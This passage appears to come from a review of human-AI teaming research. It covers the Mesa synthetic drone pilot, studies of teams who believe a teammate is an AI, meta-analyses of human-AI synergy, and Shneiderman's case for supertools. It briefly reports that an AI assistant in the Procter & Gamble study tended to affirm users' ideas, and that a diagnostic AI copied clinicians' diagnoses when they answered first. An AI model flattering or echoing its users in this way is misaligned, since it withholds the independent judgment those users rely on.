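Such a score would be harder to interpret if the pilot were software. Some programs store their knowledge in a form that engineers can inspect. *A Framework for Developing and Using Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Teams* (Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams, 2017) proposes a way for artificial agents to build and maintain shared mental models, and *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates* (Gervits, Thurston and colleagues) implements a framework of this kind for robots. An engineer could compare these stored models with a person's ratings. A neural network trained by trial and error has no explicit list of concepts to inspect. A language model can fill in the questionnaire, but its answers may be a poor guide to how it would fly the aircraft.

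The survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) notes that one study of human-agent teams could not evaluate the agents' mental models, which limited its conclusions about the team's shared thinking.

People's mental models are also hidden, and the 2022 review stresses that researchers can only infer them from behavior or self-reports. Self-reports are unreliable, and a question can change the model it is meant to measure by drawing attention to something the person had not considered. Still, researchers have repeatedly found a connection between people's ratings and their teamwork, whereas they would have to establish that connection again for each kind of program. Counting what a program pushes, and when, is a more direct test of whether it can anticipate.

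### The synthetic pilot

The drone crew in the example is modeled on one in a laboratory in Mesa, Arizona, where Nancy Cooke and her colleagues study teamwork. The Air Force Research Laboratory built a program to take the pilot's place, using ACT-R, a software architecture that imitates human memory, perception and skill learning. The program had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It could read chat messages, even misspelled ones, write its own, and keep track of the situation.

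Cooke and colleagues report the main experiment in full, and *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) is the journal article on the comparison. Thirty crews each flew five missions of up to 40 minutes, with 11 or 12 targets to photograph per mission. Volunteers served as navigator and photographer in every crew. The pilot was the program in ten crews, a third volunteer in another ten, and an experimenter in the remaining ten. The experimenter followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right time.

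The crew communicated only by text chat. For each target, the navigator had to send the pilot information about it, the pilot and photographer had to agree on altitude and airspeed, and the photographer had to report whether the picture was good. The experimenters gave the volunteers who flew with the program a template for their messages to it, because the program could not handle everything people might type.

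| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Novice human pilot | Expert human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency in processing targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Inquiries about others, first and last mission | 5.5, 5.8 | 14.2, 7.4 | 17.9, 12.7 |

Crews with the program did about as well on the overall team score as crews with a novice, as the gap between 293 and 249 was not statistically significant. However, the crews with the program were significantly less efficient at processing each target, where coordination matters most. The expert's crews did best on both measures.

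The program's own score had averaged 889 in 120 test runs with simple software partners, better than the human novices. With human partners, it averaged 608. Technical trouble explains some of the drop, as the program stopped responding in four missions and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores. But the drop also fits Cooke and colleagues' earlier prediction that the program would be more successful independently than as a team player.

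### Why it could communicate but not coordinate

According to the National Academies' committee, the program communicated successfully with its partners in restricted English but did not anticipate what they would need to know. Suppose the aircraft is two minutes from a target. If the photographer asks for the altitude, the program can interpret the question and answer it. To send the altitude unasked, it would also have to infer that the photographer doesn't have the figure, will need it soon, and is relying on the pilot for it. The program's partners had to ask for such information, which delayed their work on the targets.

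In an earlier experiment with all-human crews on the same task, recipients opened a chat message an average of 10.5 seconds after it was sent. At that rate, a question and its answer take about 21 seconds, not counting typing, while an unrequested message takes half as long. A crew that has to ask about each of a dozen targets loses several minutes of a 40-minute mission.

The committee says that the human members then "entrained" on the program, meaning that they fell into its pattern of behavior, and that coordination eventually broke down across the whole crew. Consistent with this, crews with the synthetic pilot had lower team scores in the fifth mission than in the first, although practice should have helped them. One likely reason is that people get out of the habit of volunteering information when they rarely receive any without asking.

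The message data only partly support the researchers' summary that these crews pulled information (asked for it) more than they pushed it (offered it unasked). These crews sent the fewest status updates and repeated the most requests, but they also asked fewer questions about one another's status than the other crews did. The most notable difference was that their questions did not become less frequent, while the other crews asked fewer as their members learned what to tell one another. The template may have discouraged ordinary questions, and it may also account for some of the drift.

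The expert pilot had the opposite effect. The navigators and photographers in those crews were as inexperienced as those in the other crews, but their team scores rose over the first four missions. These crews were also about four times as likely as the novice pilots' crews to overcome "roadblocks", such as a new target that appeared in mid-mission. By asking for and giving information at the right moments, the expert pilot seems to have taught the others to do the same. The National Academies' committee credits this coaching to a synthetic teammate, but the expert pilot was a human experimenter. The result gives engineers a target that no program reached in this experiment.

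### When people only believe that a teammate is a program

Crews might also coordinate badly because people expect less of a machine and treat it differently from a human teammate. To isolate this effect, experimenters can put a person in the machine's role and tell the rest of the crew that this teammate is a machine.

Before testing the real synthetic pilot, Cooke and colleagues told half of 20 crews that their pilot was synthetic and the other half that the pilot was a person at another site. All the pilots were human volunteers. Average team scores were almost the same, at 256 and 259, and the similarity and accuracy of the members' task knowledge did not differ significantly. Crews told that the pilot was synthetic made more suggestions, 696 compared with 511, which the researchers interpreted as a need to control the automation, but this difference was not statistically reliable. Members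 of these crews also rated their pilot more highly as a team member. Nine in ten later said they had suspected the pilot was human, although the question was leading.

Demir, McNeese and Cooke used the same deception in *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*. Musick, O'Neill and colleagues (2021), in *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?*, give a less favorable summary of its findings, in which crews who thought the pilot was synthetic performed worse and planned ahead less. The belief alone therefore seems to have either a small effect on performance or one that depends on the measure.

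Musick and colleagues studied 46 three-member teams playing a game about escaping from an island. The players could not talk or write, so they had to infer one another's plans from their moves. In 15 teams, everyone knew the others were human. In another 15, two players believed the third was an AI, and in the remaining 16, one player believed both teammates were AIs. *A Critique of Human-Autonomous Team Dynamics* (Shi, 2023) reports that 100 students took part and only four expressed doubts about the deception.

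In interviews afterwards, players who knew that their partners were human described anticipating one another and signaling through their movements. Those who believed they were playing with two AIs tended to concentrate on their own tasks, react to events, and make little effort to communicate. Players with one human and one supposed AI partner fell in between. They still tried to coordinate without words, and some tried to include the AI. The interviews can't establish how much this affected the results, but they suggest that coordination can also fail because people who assume a machine won't notice their signals may stop sending them.

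Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition*, had 75 students play the same game in 30 teams. Half the teams believed that one of their three members was an AI. The scores, as given by Shi, appear to count moves, so lower is better. The all-human teams did better on the easy map, with 106 to 111, and on the medium map, with 119 to 124. On the hard map they did worse, with 133 to 128 for the teams that believed they had an AI partner.

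The researchers also used Pathfinder to compare the members' mental models. Similarity in knowledge of the team averaged 0.31 in the all-human teams and 0.26 in the others, and similarity in knowledge of the task averaged 0.50 and 0.52, respectively. With 15 teams in each group and scores that varied this much, both differences could easily be due to chance. Believing that a teammate was an AI had a clearer effect on how people played than on how similar their mental models were.

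### Coordination with a silent program

In *Who/What is My Teammate?*, McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021) used real AI programs as teammates. In a simulated city, a police, a fire and a hazardous-materials responder sent vehicles to emergencies, many of which needed vehicles from more than one of them. The study compared ten teams of each possible mix, from three humans to three AIs, and 60 people took part online. The AI had learned all three roles by playing 200,000 rounds of the simulation, but it could not send chat messages.

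After the task, participants rated how well their team shared knowledge, trusted one another and interacted. The average rating, out of 100, was 74.8 in the all-human teams, 43.8 in teams with one AI, and 43.0 in teams with two. The abstract describes the mixed teams as "58% below" the all-human ones, but the drop is actually a little over 40 percent. Almost all of it came with the first AI. The survey's wording partly explains the drop. One statement was that teammates "consistently demonstrate effective listening skills", and a program that ignores the chat can hardly score well on that.

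Yet the mixed teams coordinated much better than the all-human teams, as measured by whether the right vehicles arrived together and in the right order, and scored about twice as many points. Members' sense of shared understanding therefore did not reliably indicate how well they coordinated. McNeese and colleagues even found that higher ratings of interaction went with lower scores, though mainly because the all-human teams felt closest and had no expert program to help them.

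This seems to contradict the drone experiment, but information was distributed differently in the two tasks. In the city simulation, every player could see each emergency, what it required and which vehicles had arrived. The drone crew's information was divided, so the photographer needed figures from the pilot, and the pilot needed targets from the navigator. A silent program could fit into the first team because nobody needed information from it. Designers may therefore be able to address poor anticipation partly through a better shared display, which advocates of supertools would also favor.

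### Language-model agents

Today's language models would not need the synthetic pilot's template, but it is less clear whether they have solved the problem of anticipation. In one experiment, people worked with a language-model agent in a shared workspace in real time, and the experimenters varied whether the agent tried to infer its partner's thoughts. When it did, people felt better understood and found the agent easier to understand, but the team's performance did not change significantly. Teams did worse when both parties could send messages, and most participants felt that talking added to their burden, so a program that pushes information also has to select what to leave out.

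*Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) points out a different difficulty in longer projects, where the knowledge needed is spread over people, agents, specifications and code repositories, and people reinterpret it as the work develops. Explanations can help a person learn how an AI behaves and where it goes wrong. But the learning is often one-sided because the AI does not maintain a model of the person, which was much the same weakness the synthetic pilot had.

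One remedy is to explain the agents' actions between tasks. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a tool for this, based on the debriefings that military units hold after exercises. People and AI agents complete a building task together, then use the tool to discuss what happened and why the agents acted as they did. This avoids the burden of talking during the task. However, it mainly improves the people's mental models rather than the agents', and a debriefing comes too late for a photographer who needs to know the altitude during the task.

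None of this work has counted updates and requests, as the drone experiment did, with a modern language model as the pilot. It is still unclear whether such a model can reliably tell a busy partner the right thing at the right moment.

### Does the machine have a mental model?

A critic can object that "shared mental model" is the wrong term for this because, on Groom's view, a real teammate needs a humanlike mental model and a program only behaves as if it had one. The 1993 theory suggests a practical way to approach the question. Converse and her colleagues distinguished a mental model from a store of knowledge because a person can "run" a mental model to predict what will happen. In principle, a program can do this too, whether or not it has any inner experience of understanding.

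The experiments give little reason to think that resembling a human mind makes a machine coordinate well. Engineers built the synthetic pilot to imitate human thought, but it still failed to anticipate its partners. The city simulation's AI, which learned by trial and error from a grid of numbers, coordinated well.

Cooke and her colleagues go further with their theory of interactive team cognition, which holds that a team's thinking consists of its communication and coordination. On this view, a team whose members have all the right knowledge can still fail if they don't interact well. If they are right, researchers can judge a machine's teamwork without deciding what is inside it. But the theory also weakens the case for measuring human teams by the similarity of their members' mental models, and it has to be reconciled with the studies in which teams with more similar models performed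 better. The flight simulator study of 56 pairs suggests a way to do this, since the pairs' shared knowledge seems to have helped by improving how they worked together.

How a machine represents its teammates matters more when conditions change. The National Academies' committee compares AI with working animals, which people don't usually credit with a theory of mind, an understanding of what others believe and want. Instead, animals have a "theory of behavior", which means they learn what their human partners do in a given context. The committee lists the limits of teaming with an AI that has only a theory of behavior as an open research question. A program could learn that photographers ask for the altitude two minutes before each target, and send it then, without representing what any photographer knows. That would have fixed much of what went wrong in Mesa, but it would not help a photographer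 whose camera had just failed and who needed the pilot to circle back.

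## Whether people and AI together outperform either alone

A well-coordinated team is of little use if its best member would have done better alone. Licklider hoped that people and computers working together would "think as no human brain has ever thought" (quoted in Tong). Much of the case for teaming still rests on the promise that the two can achieve together what neither could alone. Researchers have tested this promise in hundreds of experiments, and the results depend on what they compare the team with.

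### Two standards

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes *human augmentation*, in which a person with AI does better than the person alone, from *human-AI synergy*, in which the two together do better than either alone.

A team can easily do better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55 percent of the time and the AI alone 73 percent. People who saw the AI's answer before deciding were right 69 percent of the time, so the AI helped them, but they would have done better still by copying its answer every time.

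The same experimenters used the same design, with an equally accurate AI, for identifying birds in photographs. People alone scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. This synergy is possible because people and the AI make different mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, at least one of them would be right for about 95 percent of the birds and 88 percent of the reviews. People using the AI came close to that limit on the birds, but on the reviews they did worse than the AI alone, probably because they could not tell when to believe it.

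The right standard for combining people and AI depends on what an employer could use instead. If the law requires a person to make the decision, nobody can use the AI alone, so the relevant standard is augmentation, meaning that the combination outperforms the person alone. Otherwise the employer could just use whichever performs better alone, so combining them is worth the trouble only if it produces synergy, meaning that the combination outperforms both.

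### Two meta-analyses

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared results across different tasks using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, people working with AI performed better than people alone (g = 0.64, a medium to large effect) but worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (g = −0.23).

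| Experiments | People with AI against the better party (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks, with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, with open-ended output | +0.19 |
| Person stronger than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI stronger than the person | −0.54 |

The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant. The largest difference depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone, with combinations doing better when people were stronger. In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to accept advice about it. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference. Only three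 of the experiments assigned people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance.

Most of those systems predate today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Their October 2026 release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. The pattern is much the same: teams did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because fewer than one in ten comparisons included a measurement of the AI alone. Teams did better on both standards when people and AI handled different parts of the work, though this is a correlation across studies. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

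### The "cybernetic teammate"

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble that tested whether AI could provide what a human colleague provides. It analyzes the work of 791 employees who spent a day in 2024 developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert judges scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

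Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. Among people working alone without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but the two groups' proposals looked alike when they used AI. People with AI also reported a larger rise in enthusiasm and energy during the task.

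Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that AI can take over some of a human teammate's functions. The matching scores are weak evidence for this, since a calculator may also let one person keep up with two people who don't have one. The narrowing of the professional divide is better evidence, because the second person was meant to contribute another department's perspective. But an advocate of supertools could say that the software extended each employee's knowledge.

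Everyone had to produce five ideas and choose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37 percent for people with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suspect that the assistant tended to affirm its users' ideas, where a human colleague would have raised objections. People with AI still ended up with stronger proposals because their ideas were better to begin with.

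The experiment can't test for synergy because it didn't include proposals written by the AI alone. This is a serious gap because many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final text.

### Making advertisements with an agent

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested software that could not only respond to prompts, as the Procter & Gamble assistant did, but also act without being asked. They gave 2,234 people 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's report. Each person worked with either another person or an agent built on GPT-4o. The agent could chat, rewrite text, and choose or generate images in the shared workspace, and it had a chance to act every ten seconds. Only people could submit an ad. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an agent, but 94.5 percent of those working with one could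 tell.

People paired with an agent each submitted 50 percent more ads than people paired with another person, although teams of two people still made more ads in total. Independent raters scored the agent teams' text about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images about 0.14 points lower. The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. The two kinds of team did about equally well on clicks, cost per click, and how long people spent reading the advertised report.

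The agent changed how people worked more than it changed the final results. People sent it 56 percent more messages than they sent a human partner, and made 73 percent fewer edits to the text themselves. They mostly gave the agent instructions, such as asking for a picture of a professional at a desk, while human partners debated colors and apologized for stepping away to get coffee. Among people with an agent, those who kept to the task tended to produce more and better ads, while in human pairs, friendly conversation was associated with higher output. Ju and Aral gave the agent nearly all the powers of a colleague, but people treated it much like a subordinate.

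This experiment compares an agent with a human partner. It doesn't test either standard, because neither the people nor the agent worked alone.

### Trials that measured the machine alone

The clearest recent case of synergy comes from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone were right 55.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o alone 71 percent, and people working with GPT-4o did better than either. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 39 percent alone, raised people's accuracy by about 16 points. People also improved on questions the AI could not solve by itself, so they were not simply copying its answers.

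Riedl and Weidmann attribute these gains to conversation. They applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people worked either alone or with one-way advice from an AI. On every item the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than those working alone. The older experiment used different tasks and a different AI, so conversation may not be the whole explanation. But in the newer data, people whose messages showed a better grasp of what the AI knew also gained more from it. This supports teaming researchers' emphasis on communication and knowledge of one's teammates, though here only the people seem to have adapted to their partner.

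In one medical trial, summarized in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), physicians with ordinary GPT-4 had a median diagnostic score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for physicians without it and 92 percent for GPT-4 alone. Some of the same researchers then wrote new instructions for the model and tested them in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues). The clinician and the AI each analyzed a case, and the system then listed their agreements and disagreements and critiqued each diagnosis. The 70 clinicians averaged 85 percent when the AI went first and 82 percent when the clinician went first, compared with 75 percent using conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87 percent, which was not significantly different from the scores of clinicians working with it. The new design therefore achieved augmentation (outperforming people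 alone), which ordinary access had not, but it did not achieve synergy (outperforming both people alone and AI alone).

The order also affected the AI. In a sample of cases where the clinician answered first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI answered first. An AI that repeats a clinician's mistakes can't correct them, so a designer who wants synergy has to keep the two opinions independent until both are complete.

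People working with AI may not even outperform people working alone. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), an industrial study of robotics developers, found that an AI agent did not help them complete more tasks, work faster or produce solutions that worked better. The developers' inexperience with agents was a major factor.

### Why a gain supports neither camp

| Study | Person alone? | AI alone? | What the researchers varied |
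|---|---|---|---|
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Yes | No | Access to AI, and a human partner |
| Ju and Aral | No | No | Human or AI partner |
| Riedl and Weidmann | Yes | Yes | Access to AI, and which model |
| Everett and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Access to AI, and who answered first |

Most of these comparisons measure the effect of giving people an AI or replacing a colleague with one. So does a field experiment with 647 customer service workers at Alibaba, described in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), in which only the treatment group had an AI agent to supervise. Both camps would predict a gain in such a trial, since a good teammate and a good supertool should each improve the work. To choose between the two views, researchers would have to give all participants the same model and vary how it behaves or how they describe it to participants.

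The medical trials come closest to varying the design, but they compare separate groups of doctors at different times. The features that seem to have helped are also hard to assign to one side of the dispute. Everett and colleagues call their system a teammate, but its table, which sets two opinions side by side and marks where they differ, would suit a supertool equally well. Unlike most studies, a field experiment with 388 employees at Gap Inc. varied how people used AI. According to *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), presenting the AI as a "thought partner" brought gains mainly among the highest-quality work.

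Defenders of teaming can also object that few of these systems were teammates in any strong sense. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI for decision support remains largely passive, so the losses in the 2024 meta-analysis are poor evidence against active machine teammates. They don't favor supertools either, because most of the systems offered advice and gave people little control over how the AI worked. The trials were also short. Human crews learn to anticipate one another through long practice, and a person and an agent have little chance to do the same in 40 minutes or a day.

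### When the machine is usually stronger

Synergy becomes harder to achieve as AI improves. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a person reviews its answers. She has ten wrong answers to correct and ninety right ones she could spoil, so she improves the results only if she is more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. She would have to be more than 1.5 times as likely if the AI were right 60 percent of the time, and more than 99 times as likely if it were right 99 percent of the time. A reviewer who improves the results can therefore start making them worse when her company installs a better model, even if she works just as carefully.

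People may still have knowledge that the AI lacks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports tests on 3,957 items from safety-related tasks. AI alone was right on 65.3 percent of them, and committees of people were right on a further 12.7 percent, where the AI was wrong. Always choosing the right answer when either had it would therefore score 78 percent, but none of the methods tested came consistently close to achieving this gain. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found one reason in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. When they sent questions to people if the AI was unsure, accuracy rose only from 68.9 to 69.3 percent, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

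*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) formalizes the limit. In its model, synergy is possible only if an improving AI becomes good enough to help a person before it becomes good enough to replace her. The range of AI accuracy between these two points narrows as the person's information overlaps more with the AI's. A doctor working with a very accurate AI may have nothing to add if she has read only the same chart, but she can still contribute if she has examined the patient.

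Augmentation, in which people do better with AI than without it, becomes too easy to achieve when the AI is stronger, because people can raise their scores by copying it, without any teamwork. One response, which the 2026 meta-analysis tentatively suggests, is to divide the task and give people the parts they still do better. Whether the person or the AI is stronger then depends on the part.

In other cases a person stays in charge for reasons unrelated to average accuracy. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that research on human-AI teams sets full automation aside and assumes that people remain accountable for the final decision. The Air Force, for example, requires a human operator to authorize a drone's missile launch, but not because operators have outscored the software. If that requirement stays, the useful comparison is how well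 operators decide with different designs of controls and displays.

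## The case for building supertools, and the replies

Ben Shneiderman has worked on controls and displays since the 1970s. In 1982 he coined the term "direct manipulation" for software in which people point at visible objects, see the effect of each action immediately and can easily reverse it. Dragging a file into a trash can is an example. His case against machine teammates grew out of this work. He presented much of that case in 1997, in two public debates with Pattie Maes, who led a research group on software agents at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

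### The 1997 debates

In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), Shneiderman showed a screen that plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days until officials decided on their treatment. Some lines of dots looked like a bug, but when the researchers clicked on them, they found a group of teenagers from one county, all brought in on the same day for drug possession. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a human eye picks up in a tenth of a second.

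Maes wanted software that learned its user's interests, took initiative and kept running while the user did other things. One of her group's programs, Kasbah, bought and sold second-hand goods. A seller could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9, and avoid lowering the price until the end of two months. She compared using such software to hiring a mechanic. Even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she wouldn't want to fix it herself, and she would happily give up control over the details if the mechanic did the job reasonably well.

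Maes and Shneiderman ended up closer than the billing of their debate suggested. Maes showed a slide saying that agents complement direct manipulation, and that users must understand their agents and never feel out of control. Shneiderman replied that he might have written the slide himself. He conceded "half a point" by accepting that software could adapt out of sight, as a car engine adjusts to the temperature, as long as its behavior stays predictable to the user.

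Shneiderman conceded nothing on responsibility, which he called the central issue. Maes had suggested that his autofocus camera was a kind of agent. Someone used that camera to photograph the debate, and almost every picture came out focused on the poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, and he also blamed the photographer and the manufacturer, but not the camera itself.

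Some of his other evidence is now outdated. He said that talking to computers in ordinary language had not succeeded, and pointed to commercial products that had disappeared. Maes's explanation of the disagreement has held up better. She thought they were looking at different problems, since he studied trained professionals with well-organized data and she studied untrained people using the web.

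### A camera, an airbag and a piano

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, treats machine automation and human control as two separate dimensions. His framework has four corners, which combine high or low automation with high or low control. Engineers had often read the ten levels of automation as a single scale on which more automation always means less human control, and Shneiderman admits that his own textbook repeated this view.

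| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Piano, bicycle | Camera, elevator |
| **Low human control** | Clock, mousetrap, land mine | Airbag, pacemaker |

Shneiderman recommends combining high automation with high human control for complex, poorly understood tasks in changing conditions. A phone's camera offers both. It sets the aperture, focuses and corrects for shaking hands, while the person holding it sees the picture before taking it, chooses the framing and can touch the screen to move the focus. Shneiderman doesn't want every machine to work this way, because an airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, and a pianist wants to do the playing herself for the skill and pleasure of it.

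He also warns of two extremes, excessive automation and excessive human control. He favors interlocks to prevent too much human control, such as the lock that keeps a self-cleaning oven shut above 600°F, or the one that lets a pilot engage reverse thrust only when sensors in the landing gear detect that the plane is on the ground.

Shneiderman's most detailed example is a pump that gives morphine to a hospital patient. A simple drip delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and little control. A more automatic pump could choose doses based on the time of day and body sensors, but sensors do not measure how much pain the patient feels. A third design lets the patient squeeze a trigger for a dose, then locks for six to ten minutes and limits the total dose over a few hours. In the design he prefers, the patient still squeezes the trigger, software chooses a suitable dose, the pump explains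 any limit, and staff in a control center watch hundreds of pumps for failures.

In the preferred design the patient can ask for more morphine and the pump can refuse, so "high human control" cannot mean that the person always has the last word. In the camera example, either the photographer or the camera makes each decision, such as the aperture, so the old trade-off still holds for any single decision. It disappears only for the picture as a whole, because the photographer hands over decisions she doesn't care about and gains influence over the ones she does. The framework works well when a designer can tell in advance which decisions the user will care about. Shneiderman himself asks for objective measures of control and autonomy, because without them two designers could put the same machine in different corners of the framework.

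### Four replacements for four images

In a second paper from the same year, with the same main title as the first, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) asks designers to change their language and imagery. Shneiderman (2022) expanded on these papers in a book, also called *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. In it, he describes people as "supertool builders" and contrasts four common images of AI with four that he prefers.

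| Image he rejects | Image he prefers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent agent | Supertool | A phone's camera |
| Teammate | Teleoperated device | A surgical robot |
| Autonomous system | Control center | The rooms from which NASA runs its Mars rovers |
| Humanlike robot | Active appliance | A dishwasher |

Shneiderman's *Human-Centered AI*, a 2021 essay in the policy magazine Issues in Science and Technology, gives an example of the last contrast. An engineer who imagines a humanlike helper for old people might build a robot that clears the dinner table and carries the plates to the kitchen. Shneiderman would build a small dishwasher into the table, or put one beside it, so that an older person could slide the plates in. He thinks the robot would erode the person's agency and the dishwasher would support it. That seems right for someone who can manage the plates, but the robot might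 preserve more independence for someone who can't lift them.

### Responsibility

Shneiderman bases the four contrasts on differences he sees between people and computers in responsibility, capabilities and creativity. He holds that a computer is never legally or morally responsible for anything, and that calling it a teammate blurs this. He says the Mars rovers, for example, are not teammates. A rover has considerable autonomy because radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer it around a rock in real time. But people in a control room decide where it should go, and if it gets stuck in sand, they and their managers have to explain why.

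In July 2021, Shneiderman presented his approach in *Human-Centered AI* (2021) to a National Academies workshop on human-AI teaming, held for the Air Force. The committee replied to him by name the following year. It agreed that people are legally and morally responsible for what they do, and added that people work better when they are closely engaged. But it denied that a teammate has to be human, an equal, or in control. The armed forces have long worked with birds and nonhuman mammals. After an apartment building collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, trained dogs and drones searched the site alongside soldiers and police, and each depended on the others.

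A search dog can be a teammate even though nobody would hold it responsible for missing a survivor. Its handler or trainer might have to answer for that instead. So the argument that a machine can't be a teammate because it can't be responsible fails. The committee also holds that who controls whom is separate from who is on the team. This is plainly true of human teams, where a captain can overrule a copilot.

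The committee doesn't count everything useful as a teammate. A soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but they share no understanding with him and don't adjust to what he does.

The comparison to animals is a weaker answer to Shneiderman's other worry, that the word will mislead people. A handler knows roughly what a dog can understand, but a program that writes confident paragraphs about a building's structure is much easier to mistake for a human colleague. The committee also calls it misleading to encourage people to treat AI as human by giving it humanlike features, which is close to what Shneiderman had been saying since 1997.

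The committee conceded that the AI systems of 2022 fell "substantially short" of an effective teammate. This also helps Shneiderman, because a company selling such a system as a teammate would have been overselling it. The committee argued that the need for coordination grows as machines become more capable. Shneiderman would probably agree, but he could still ask why "teammate" should appear in a cockpit manual if it describes a research goal.

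### Distinctive capabilities

Computers can search enormous databases, use sensors that no person has, and put thousands of items on a screen at once. Shneiderman thinks that designers who imagine the computer as a teammate neglect these strengths and copy what a human colleague would do. He describes a rescue robot whose designers made it send text messages to its operators about what its camera saw, when a photograph or a video would have given them more information faster.

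His counterexample is the da Vinci surgical robot, which is not designed to behave like an assistant surgeon. The surgeon sits at a console and guides small instruments inside the patient's body, which allows more precise incisions in hard-to-reach organs.

The committee replies that a good team needs members with different abilities. An AI teammate should do what AI does best, or work that people would rather not do, and nobody should expect a drone to search a ruined building the way a person would. By this standard, a robot that doesn't show the operator its pictures is a bad teammate as well as a bad tool. Coactive design leads to the same conclusion because it requires that the operator can see what matters.

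But a definition can't refute Shneiderman's point, which is about designers' habits. The synthetic pilot in the Mesa drone experiments gives him some support. Its engineers modeled it on human memory and had it communicate by chat, so its partners had to ask for an altitude that an ordinary instrument panel could have shown them continuously. In the engineers' defense, the committee treats training as a special case, because a program used in training may have to stand in for a missing person. Two such cases don't establish that the metaphor causes bad designs. Researchers could test that claim by giving several engineering teams the same problem, describing the machine as a teammate to only half of them, and comparing what they build.

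Text is also useful. An operator responsible for six robots can't study six video feeds at once, but she can read a message about a possible survivor in the second room and know which feed to look at. The robot should send the picture with the message.

### Creativity after the proofs of 2026

Shneiderman credits discovery to people, noting that they always author scientific papers, whatever instruments they use. In the 2021 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he rejected the idea that autonomous machines could exceed or replace human creativity. He added that machines lack curiosity and that computers with machine learning "repeat the past, including its mistakes".

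This part of his case has fared worst. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication, a basic operation in computing that combines two square grids of numbers into a third. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for grids with n rows and n columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and decades of work had brought the exponent down to just above 2.37. The new paper proves that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25, and OpenAI formalized the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Researchers had long conjectured, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, that people could multiply matrices almost as fast as they could write down the entries, but the proof rules this out.

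A system that settles a question open for 57 years, contrary to what many experts expected, is not repeating the past. If creativity means producing ideas that are new and valuable, computers now have it. The claim about authorship has also become harder to defend. *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the only author named on the paper is "OpenAI", and that the company credited an unnamed internal model with the faster method it had published in October.

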